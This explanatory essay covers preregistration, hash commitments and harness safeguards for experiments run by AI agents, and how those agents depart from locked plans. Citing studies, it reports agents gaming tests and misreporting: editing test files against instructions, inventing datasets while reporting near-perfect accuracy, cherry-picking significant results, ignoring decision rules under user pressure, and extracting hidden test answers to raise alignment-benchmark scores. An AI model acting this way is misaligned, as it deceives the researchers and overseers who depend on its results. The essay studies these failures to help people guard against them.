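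In the sycophancy experiment, the laboratory could test the analysis code on two invented sets of scores. The code should return "not supported" for a set that shows no difference between the methods, and "supported" for a set that shows a 5-point fall in caving with no loss of capability. Faults often arise before the analysis, so it would be better to test the whole experiment this way, for example by comparing two groups of copies that both had ordinary fine-tuning.

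Controls detect only the faults they exercise. After some early failures, the test-hardening study added a planted defect that a new test had to catch, to confirm that the system was collecting new tests at all. This control worked, but it did not exercise the limit on reply length.

### What a hash proves

Shin and colleagues also hashed the text of each plan before using that experiment's seeds. They used SHA-256, a standard method that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing "3 points" to "2 points" in a plan produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same hash. A researcher can therefore publish a plan's hash, keep the plan private and release it after the experiment. Anyone can then hash the released file and check that the result matches the published hash.

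A plain hash does not always keep a secret. A seed is often a whole number below 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary computer can hash all of those within minutes to see which one matches. The researcher therefore joins the seed to a long random string, called a salt, before hashing:

commitment = SHA-256(salt + seed)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values for every seed, far too many to try. The researcher opens the commitment by publishing both the salt and the seed.

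*SlowLab* published salted commitments for the seeds that generated its test sites. If the researchers had replaced sites that gave disappointing results, the seeds would no longer match the commitments. Outsiders cannot yet check this, because the seeds remain secret so that the sites can test future agents.

A hash contains no date, and the time Git attaches to each recorded version comes from the author's own computer, which the author can set to anything. Evidence of when a plan was locked therefore has to come from someone else. The test-hardening study uploaded the plan for its second experiment to a public website before the program that would run it existed. The paper notes that this is a public record but not an independent registry. *SlowLab* had a small gap because its lock left out the preregistration documents themselves. The researchers recorded the hashes of those documents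 after the run, from a version they had uploaded before it. A registry that sets the date itself and does not allow later edits gives stronger evidence of when a plan was locked.

Even with a reliable date, a hash shows only that a plan existed by then, and the plan may be bad or one of many. A researcher could publish hashes of 20 different plans, carry them all out and reveal only one that succeeded. If each plan were an independent test at the 5% level and none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one success would still be 64%. Hashes make this easier than ordinary registration does, because nobody can see from them that the plans are variations on one experiment. A laboratory that relies on hashes should number them and reveal all the plans by a fixed date.

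### Running the experiment first

An agent could run an experiment on Monday, like the result, register a plan for it on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday. The hashes would match and the dates would be in the right order, but the plan would provide no protection, because the agent already knew the result when it wrote it. A secret first run in medicine would require a trial with real patients, while one with AI may cost a few dollars.

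How much the agent gains depends on why Monday's run succeeded. It may have succeeded by luck. In the sycophancy experiment, the difference between two averages of five runs had a standard error of 0.95 points. If an agent privately tried 20 worthless variations of the method, each with new seeds, the best would appear to reduce caving by about 1.8 points. If the agent then registered that variation with the same seeds, the official experiment would produce nearly the same result. Listing the seeds in the plan stops an agent from replacing disappointing runs, but it would also make it easier to repeat a lucky result this way.

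The remedy is again to use new seeds, chosen after registration by a method that nobody controls. For example, the plan could state that the seeds will come from hashing the plan together with a random number that a public service publishes the day after registration.

New seeds do not help if Monday's run succeeded because of a biased choice by the agent, such as a weak baseline or a prompt that happens to favour the new method. That advantage would appear with every seed, so the registered experiment would reproduce it.

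A laboratory can require the harness's complete log from before the registration. This would reveal private runs that the agent made inside that harness, but not runs by another agent, under another account or on a researcher's own laptop. A company that owns all its computers could probably track every large training run, but it would struggle to track someone who rescored stored replies under a different rule.

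The agent should be free to make pilot runs before registration, provided it discloses them and the final test uses something that was unavailable when they were made. Pilot runs reveal faults, and in the sycophancy experiment they supplied the standard deviation of 1.5 points on which the decision rule depends.

That something might be a set of test questions held by another team, or data that do not exist yet. After the second failure, Meiklejohn turned to a new Goose concert, which no earlier attempt could have used. But each concert is new only once, as Meiklejohn notes, so it becomes less useful as a test with each reuse, like any other held-out set.

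### Choosing the plan that will succeed

A researcher may be able to choose a plan that will succeed without a private run. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, calls this "pre-hacking". Maziarz argues that results in many fields are fragile, meaning that different defensible designs and analyses lead to different answers, and that journals reward results that differ from those already published. Researchers who must preregister therefore have a reason to register whichever design they expect to give a publishable answer, and experts can often guess which one will. For example, a drug company can follow its plan perfectly after choosing to recruit the patients most likely to benefit. It can also choose to compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects, which tends to make the benefit look larger.

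Maziarz's argument also applies to honest researchers. If 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, each with a flawless plan, on average one will get a false positive at the 5% level. Readers could correct for this by counting the registered studies, but the count will not be enough if the teams also choose different designs, because their results will then vary by more than chance.

Maziarz does not measure how often pre-hacking happens, and much of the evidence that results are fragile comes from studies in which many teams analysed the same data. The argument still seems sound, and it probably applies more strongly to agents. A single laboratory can run 20 agents on the same data in place of 20 teams. An agent has also been trained on a large share of the published literature, so it may be able to predict which baseline is easy to beat, even if nobody has asked it to look for one.

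This is a good reason for people to choose or question the baseline and the metric themselves, even when the agent drafts the plan. One alternative Maziarz mentions is to run all the defensible versions of an analysis and report the whole range. Agents can often do this easily, though it is laborious for people. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment are an example. If each version required new training runs, a laboratory could run only a few.

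### Registering a study for the next model

Thomas and colleagues describe a protocol for studies in which a language model produces or labels the data, for example by judging thousands of documents. The researcher develops the prompts and analysis on current models, then registers them with an exact description of which future models are eligible. The final test uses the first eligible model released after the plan's date, so the researcher cannot run it privately before registering.

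Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One asked what share of 100 scientific peer reviews an AI had written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the answer should be none. The other used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked how often the second day had fewer calories, which was about half the time. They tried 11 configurations on each of 20 models from four companies. The configurations differed in the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items in each prompt. They counted a result as a hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration reached that threshold on the next model to be released:

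| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these comparisons used models that already existed. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a hack on the previous model failed to produce one on Grok 4.20.

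A more cunning researcher would get somewhat more hacks past the protocol. If they registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, the protocol would still have blocked at least 60% of hacks. If only one company's models were eligible, it would have blocked at least half, though some of those samples were very small.

The protocol does not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day was more often the one with fewer calories, the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

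The figure of about 73% needs care because the thresholds were low. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached 53%. Among configurations that had just produced a hack, 27% reached 53% again on the next model. Choosing a configuration because it had worked therefore gave almost no advantage, which is the protocol's purpose. But a researcher who registered a configuration at random would still have got a false result about a quarter of the time. With 100 pairs, picking days at random would select the second day at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. A conventional test at the 5% level would have required 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model, so the diary task provides little evidence about how well strong hacks carry over.

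In the review task, hacking still gave an advantage. 26% of the hacks reached the threshold again, compared with 12% of all results. Four of the six hacks that carried over put ten reviews into a single prompt, which raised the false-positive rate in both Google and Anthropic models. The protocol cannot block a hack that depends on a weakness the next model also has.

Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a newer model is no substitute for registration, because a researcher could then search for a configuration that hacks the new model. At least one of their 11 configurations worked on four of the six models released after their registration. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and report only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes plans public after a delay. These rules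 may deter people, but an agent could easily reword a plan enough to avoid looking like a duplicate.

The protocol also assumes that a model does not exist until its release. AI companies test their models internally first, so their staff might have access to the next model months early. A study by one of these companies would be more convincing if only other companies' models were eligible.

A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. That is a small part of most academic projects but a long time for an agent that can finish an experiment in an afternoon, so waiting makes most sense for results that people intend to publish or act on.

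Thomas and colleagues tested only tasks with two possible labels, and they did not study experiments that train a model. The laboratory in the sycophancy example could still use the idea by registering a test of its method on the next small open model from another developer. This would change the estimand, which covered one particular model. If the method failed on the new model, the laboratory would have to repeat the experiment on the original model with new seeds to find out whether the first result had been luck or the method worked only on that model.

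## How AI agents depart from the plan they are given

People can write a good plan, lock it and prove its date, and the agent may still do something else. Meiklejohn's methodology rejected the 90-second rule in writing, and the program's first code used that rule anyway. Agents depart from their plans in four main ways:

- selective reporting, in which the agent tries several analyses and reports the one that looks best
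- drift, in which the agent's code does something other than what the plan describes, often because it is quicker
- compliance with a user, in which the agent bends the analysis towards the result that the person wants
- a verdict that ignores the decision rule, even though the numbers behind it are correct

One run can combine several of these, but they need different safeguards.

### Selective reporting

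When nobody fixes the analysis in advance, agents readily search for significant results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. Picking the best of about 15 independent tests would produce the first rate, and picking the best of about 41 would produce the second.

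That request invited a search, so the agents did not break any plan. But agents can also select results while apparently trying not to. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search when it analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Other agents did not select. With data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable.

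Gunsilius and colleagues could measure this because software can return an agent to its starting state, with no memory of the results. Their method works as follows:

1. Save the code for the analysis that the agent reported.
2. Run the code on many subsamples of the data, and note which ones give a p-value at least as favourable as the original.
3. Reset the agent, give it the same prompt with each subsample, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.

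The selection multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by its rate on all subsamples. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of such a low p-value when the agent has chosen this analysis and there is no real effect:

corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value

If the agent chooses the analysis twice as often on favourable subsamples as it does overall, λ is 2 and the correction raises a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. An agent that always chooses the same analysis has a λ of 1, so its p-values need no correction. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%.

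The correction requires many extra runs and covers only the agent's choices. It assumes that the researcher did not reword the prompt after seeing results and that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran. Some agents tried to correct their own p-values for the number of tests, but this failed because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying the whole analysis in advance would avoid the problem but also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

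Selection can also come from the design of the harness. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Both used older models than the ones above; The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini. Luo and colleagues invented a task to make sure that it had not appeared in either system's training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the correct answer was "accept" or "reject".

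Both systems produce several candidate experiments, and an automatic judge picks the most promising one. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A judge that ignored test scores would have made the same choices before and after the reversal.

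| Candidate the system picked | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

The systems could do this without breaking any rule because their designers had given the judge the test scores. Withholding the scores until the method is frozen, as Lu and colleagues do, would prevent it.

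The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy tests before it had any results of its own. Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets with coded names, in random order, and asked it to choose four. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A plan that names the datasets would prevent both kinds of selection.

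### Drift during implementation

Luo and colleagues also secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers in training.

Neither system peeked, but in five of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 departed from its instructions by using only part of the supplied data or inventing a dataset. It reported 100% accuracy in three of these runs and 97% in a fourth. Agent Laboratory did much the same in two of its 20 runs, and in one of them it logged faster prototyping as its reason for inventing a dataset. Neither of the two resulting papers mentioned the change, and the papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too.

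In another test, Luo and colleagues checked whether systems report whichever metric makes their results look better. They supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours, then corrupted the test data so that one measure would look worse. They found no sign that either system picked the better-looking measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether it looked better or worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss. The substitution looks more like carelessness than cheating, but an agent that replaces the primary metric has still departed from the plan.

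Alizadeh and colleagues compared how many statistical models agents planned with how many they ran. The researchers instructed each agent to write a plan without running any analysis, then execute it exactly as written and document any deviations.

| Group | Average number planned | Average number run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 53 |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 19 | 18 |
| Human teams | 10 | 16 to 18 |

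Codex's runs varied widely around their average, delivering from 2 to 58 models. Three runs delivered only two, although every plan had called for at least 14. Some of Claude Code's extra models were probably planned. Alizadeh and colleagues counted planned models by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of immigration measures, which leaves out any sensitivity checks that the plan also listed. Measuring drift this way requires plans that list every analysis individually.

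Agents can also depart from a plan when its instructions are impossible to follow. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which one of the supplied tests contradicts the written specification. No honest program can satisfy both, so the right response is to report the contradiction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts. In one case, a model dropped a rule that the specification required and then reported that "all five tests pass". A Qwen model edited the test file in 18 attempts, despite an explicit instruction not to, and called one of these edits a bug fix.

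In a separate part of the study, the same GPT model answered 200 questions about hypothetical dilemmas and never chose the shortcut. A laboratory therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it will follow the plan. The study tested agents on programming tasks, not experiments, but a locked plan could easily create the same situation. If the sycophancy specification named a file that did not exist, or required more training runs than its budget allowed, the agent would have to choose between reporting the conflict and quietly working around it. Stopping to ask therefore needs to be an acceptable way to finish the task.

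An agent can also depart from a plan because it never read the plan. Meta's agent for A/B tests keeps its procedures in 97 sets of instructions, called skills, and loads the ones it judges relevant. Daley and colleagues point out that failing to load a skill produces no signal, unlike a badly formed command, which produces an error. The harness should therefore load the plan at the start of every session.

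### Giving users the result they want

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested whether agents will manipulate an analysis on request. In 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed data from four published political science papers, all with null or nearly null results. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result.

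*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions and when the user openly asked for a significant result, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. But when the user presented the request as a way of reporting uncertainty, asking them to explore the limits of what the data could support, the agents searched systematically through alternative models and produced inflated estimates. Hall, who worked on the study, writes in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agents were "surprisingly responsible" and even scolded the researchers, but that they "could be jailbroken easily".

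The successful wording resembles a legitimate request. Running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting the whole range is good practice, and Maziarz mentions it as one remedy for fragile results. It becomes p-hacking when the agent reports one end of the range as the finding. An agent can hardly tell which of these a user intends, but a plan can settle this by listing the versions in advance and requiring the agent to report them all. Inflation in the study was greater where the research design allowed more analytical freedom, which suggests that a tighter plan leaves less room for this kind of persuasion.

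Meta's staff used a similar approach on real experiments. One user noted that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to investigate "if there are any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". Such requests occasionally succeeded, though Daley and colleagues do not report how often. Tested code calculates every number in the agent's reports, but the agent chooses which calculations to run, so a report can mislead through its choice of days even when the arithmetic is correct.

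Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results. Meta allows any search for debugging, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began.

Pressure can also make an agent produce an answer where none is possible. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published results, including some for which the data or code were unavailable. In those cases, the agent should have reported that the material was missing. Claude Code did so every time under neutral instructions, but only 70% of the time when the prompt nudged it towards confirming the published findings. Codex fell from 90% to 60%. This harm was not visible in accuracy over all the tasks,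 which hardly changed for Claude Code and rose from 62% to 74% for Codex.

A user's opinion seems to affect agents less than a user's instructions do. Alizadeh and colleagues told some agents that they were social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 and Codex's from 3 to 4, changes that could easily be due to chance. The agents' estimates did not change, but among human teams that had analysed the same data, those opposed to immigration produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams.

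### Verdicts that ignore the rule

Explicitly instructing Claude Code to select supportive results had a far larger effect, raising its supportive verdicts from 2 to 18. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to plans that left out a decision rule for reaching the verdict. Their instructions listed 11 things that each plan had to specify, from the choice of countries to the sensitivity checks. A decision rule was not on the list, so Claude Code did not violate the instructions by omitting one.

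Their counts suggest that omission is only part of the explanation:

| Claude Code's plan | Supportive verdicts, neutral instructions | Supportive verdicts, told to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Contains no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Plans without a rule rose only from nine to 12, which cannot account for 16 more supportive verdicts. Most runs with a rule seem to have disregarded it, since the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. In three runs, Claude Code openly loosened the standard. In one of them, it wrote that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary, then used a more lenient count instead of the test its main analysis required, which was not significant. In another, it wrote "the decision rule I commit to here" in its conclusion, when it already had the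 results.

Codex, whose verdicts barely changed, wrote more rules when it was told to look for support. Three of its plans had a separate section for the decision rule, compared with none before. But the number of plans that would accept either of two results as support rose from one to five, which gives a false hypothesis two chances to pass. If an agent wrote such a rule into a plan and a laboratory locked it, the agent could follow the plan perfectly and still have an unfairly high chance of finding support.

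The rule for turning scores into a verdict should be a required field that a person fills in or approves, and the harness should not start while the field is empty. A program, rather than the agent, should then apply the rule to the scores. Meta's reporting tool already does part of this by issuing a report only when every required section is complete and every table and figure comes from tested code. A complete section can still contain the wrong conclusion, so the program has to calculate the verdict as well as check that one exists.

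Human teams have this weakness too. Among the 73 that had analysed the immigration data, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

Balani and Panda separated the interpretation from the calculation completely. They gave a model fixed summaries of results, so that it could not change any numbers, and varied only the instructions. Another model then compared each report with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the report's factual conclusion was wrong, out of 30 attempts in each case:

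| Data | Neutral | Asked to be honest | Asked to look for significance | Asked to be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Good evidence of no effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The errors did not always favor the result the user wanted. When the model had too little data and was told to look for significance, most reports described the inconclusive result as a credible null, although the study was too small to rule out an effect. The sycophancy specification guards against this error with a numerical rule that includes a separate "inconclusive" category. The model in this experiment had no such rule, so the results don't show whether it would have followed one.

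The 97% figure matters to any laboratory that asks an agent to criticise another agent's results. When told to find every weakness, the model treated a real and consistent effect as suspect, for reasons such as the sample size and even the uniformity of the results. A critical reviewer is useful for finding problems, but it should not decide the verdict. Each row of the table is based on a single summary, so other data might give very different percentages.

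### What the paper, the log and the plan reveal

Most of these departures would be hard to detect from a finished paper. To measure how hard, Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit projects from the two AI scientist systems. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first gave the model only the task description and the paper, and then added the logs and code.

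| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when given only the paper. Access to logs and code helped considerably, most of all in detecting leaked test data, which an auditor can find by reading how the code divides the data. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted these faults by hand and altered the logs to match. Natural faults might be easier or harder to spot.

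Even with the logs, the auditor missed 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. These false alarms would be a serious burden if faults were less common than in the experiment. If 100 out of 1,000 projects had a fault, the auditor would flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others, so people would have to investigate more than four flags on average to find one real fault. A newer model would probably do better.

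An exact plan should make the auditor's job easier, because the auditor only has to check whether the agent used the benchmark and metric that the plan names. Otherwise, it has to judge whether a benchmark was suitable or a metric was fair, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Luo and colleagues did not test whether an exact plan makes auditing easier.

A plan can also expose a choice that leaves no trace in the log. An agent can look at the data, notice which analysis will work and run only that one. The log then shows one analysis and no sign of a search, as in Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths. If people had fixed the analysis before the agent saw the data, they could see at once that the agent had run a different one. Without a plan, they would need something like the replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues to discover that the choice depended on the result.

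The log is still necessary, because a report can describe the planned experiment accurately when the agent did something else. In the Luo study, papers left out the invented datasets, and only the code or logs revealed them. The four kinds of departure compare as follows:

| Departure | What a lock can prevent | What comparing the log with the plan can expose | What both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
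| Selective reporting | Extra training runs and repeated use of the test | Unplanned analyses, including any that the report omits | Searches outside the harness |
| Drift | Changes to the locked data, prompts and scoring code | Smaller datasets, substitute metrics and missing runs | Faults that were already in the locked files |
| Compliance with a user | Changes that the user has no authority to make | Exclusions and comparisons that the user requested | A plan that the user slanted from the start |
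| Verdict that ignores the rule | A wrong verdict, if a program calculates it | A wrong verdict, if the agent writes it | Slanted wording around a correct verdict |

The first column assumes that the harness enforces the lock. If the plan is only a document that the agent is supposed to follow, it prevents none of these departures, and they will be caught only if someone compares the plan with what the agent did.

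Slanted wording may be the hardest departure to control. When Balani and Panda's model had good evidence of no effect and instructions to look for significance, its factual conclusion was right in all 30 reports, but 27 of them were more positive or more negative in tone than a neutral account. A hurried reader could get the wrong impression, although a separate check found that only 5 of the experiment's 480 reports made a result look better than the data supported. The harness could print the verdict and the main numbers at the top of every report, before the agent's text, but it could not stop the agent from explaining them away further down.

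There is little evidence that a laboratory can avoid these departures by choosing a trustworthy model. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 gave the supportive verdicts it was asked for, while Codex with GPT-5.5 largely did not. But on the impossible coding tasks, the newer Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. A more capable model is not necessarily safer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to use sound methods from its ability to resist pressure, and argues that reliable analysis needs both.

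Gunsilius and colleagues add that findings about particular models soon go out of date. A laboratory would therefore have to repeat its own tests whenever it changed models. It could, for instance, give the agent a locked plan, data that contain no real effect, and a user who badly wants a positive result.

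## Fixed benchmarks in automated alignment research

An agent has less room to distort a result when the result is a score calculated by software outside its control. Two studies by researchers at Anthropic relied on this in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People fixed the measure of success before the work began, and the agents chose and tested the methods. Both studies searched for a good method rather than testing a hypothesis, so they show what happens when people fix the measure and leave almost everything else open.

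### Training a strong model with a weak one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the problem imitates this with two models. A small model, the teacher, labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The aim is to find a training method that lets the student outperform the teacher instead of repeating the teacher's mistakes.

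The measure of success, called performance gap recovered (PGR), comes from Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It needs the accuracy of the teacher, the accuracy of the student, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's wrong labels. Dividing by the gap makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but it also magnifies noise. With this 20-point gap, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

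Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies was better. The other two tasks were checking maths solutions and checking code.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) on the main task was 0.23. This is a reasonable result for the problem, since Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on a similar task with the simplest method.

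Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each had its own isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. Their machines did not hold the correct labels. An agent submitted its predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR. After a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97. In the invented example, that would mean a student with 79.4% accuracy instead of 64.6%.

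The conditions of the comparison favour the agents. The two researchers spent about 112 hours, if they worked eight-hour days. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked to the test that produced the 0.97, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned it into a validation set. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

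Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding tasks, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at checking code.

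The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. They suspect that their way of reading the model's own preferences was too crude. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best method, though it does show that a method can score well on small models without producing a clear gain on a large one.

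### Gaming that nobody predicted

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with the problem. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of gaming:

- exploiting accidental patterns in the datasets
- repeatedly selecting lucky seeds
- extracting hidden test answers
- finding the answers to coding questions without using either model

The formula for PGR rules out none of these. It depends only on three accuracy figures, not on how the student became accurate, so a shortcut that doesn't use the teacher counts as much as a real advance in weak-to-strong supervision. Shortcuts were so common in maths and coding that the researchers let the agents develop methods only on the chat task.

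Wen and colleagues predicted none of the gaming, although they had worked hard to remove patterns that an agent could exploit. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extreme, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score. A service that reveals less with each submission, such as Blum and Hardt's Ladder, might work better than a cap.

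Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts. This works only when someone recognises the gaming. Lucky seeds are harder to disqualify, because an agent that tries several seeds for good reasons also ends up with a favourable one. The maths and coding results are better evidence of a real advance than the 0.97 figure.

### A prescribed workflow did worse than none

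During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving the agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, plan, code, quickly check the code, run full training, analyze the results, and repeat. Agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went from planning to a compute-intensive training run without testing it first. Agents without a workflow tested the assumption with a small experiment, and ran full training only if it held.

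Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance also led to much worse results. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and an agent committed to them could not respond to early signs of failure. Wen and colleagues caution that these findings come from development logs and are "not validated at full scale", though the pattern was consistent across many runs.

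Some direction helped in the full-scale runs, where nine agents that each received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, did better than nine that received none. The undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still reached almost triple the human baseline.

A specification that fixes the order of an agent's work may therefore hinder the agent more than one that fixes only how to score the result. The evidence applies to searches for a method, where early failures should change what the agent does next. When an agent is testing one chosen method, changing course after early results would undermine the test.

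### Ten failures and three kinds of benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a stricter environment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten ways a model can misbehave, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes.

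The environment used benchmarks in three roles:

- Hill-climbing benchmarks, three to five for each failure, produced the score that the agents tried to raise. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but never saw the test questions.
- A held-out benchmark tested whether the improvement carried over to different material. For sycophancy, for example, it used a new dataset in which the user keeps pushing back over several turns.
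- Capability benchmarks checked that the model had not lost general knowledge, mathematical ability or the ability to follow instructions.

Each agent submitted a trained model rather than a list of answers. A separate program ran the tests, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading the held-out data.

For each hill-climbing benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

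closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the score of the untrained model. If training raises a score from 40% to 70%, the closed fraction is 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which means multiplying all n of them and taking the nth root:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean penalises uneven progress, and a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a test of the feedback that models give on users' work, and 33% on a test based on personal disputes. Its overall score was 26%, which implies about 8% on the remaining benchmark. An ordinary average would have been about 36%. The geometric mean made it harder for the agents to offset a weak result on one benchmark by improving further on another.

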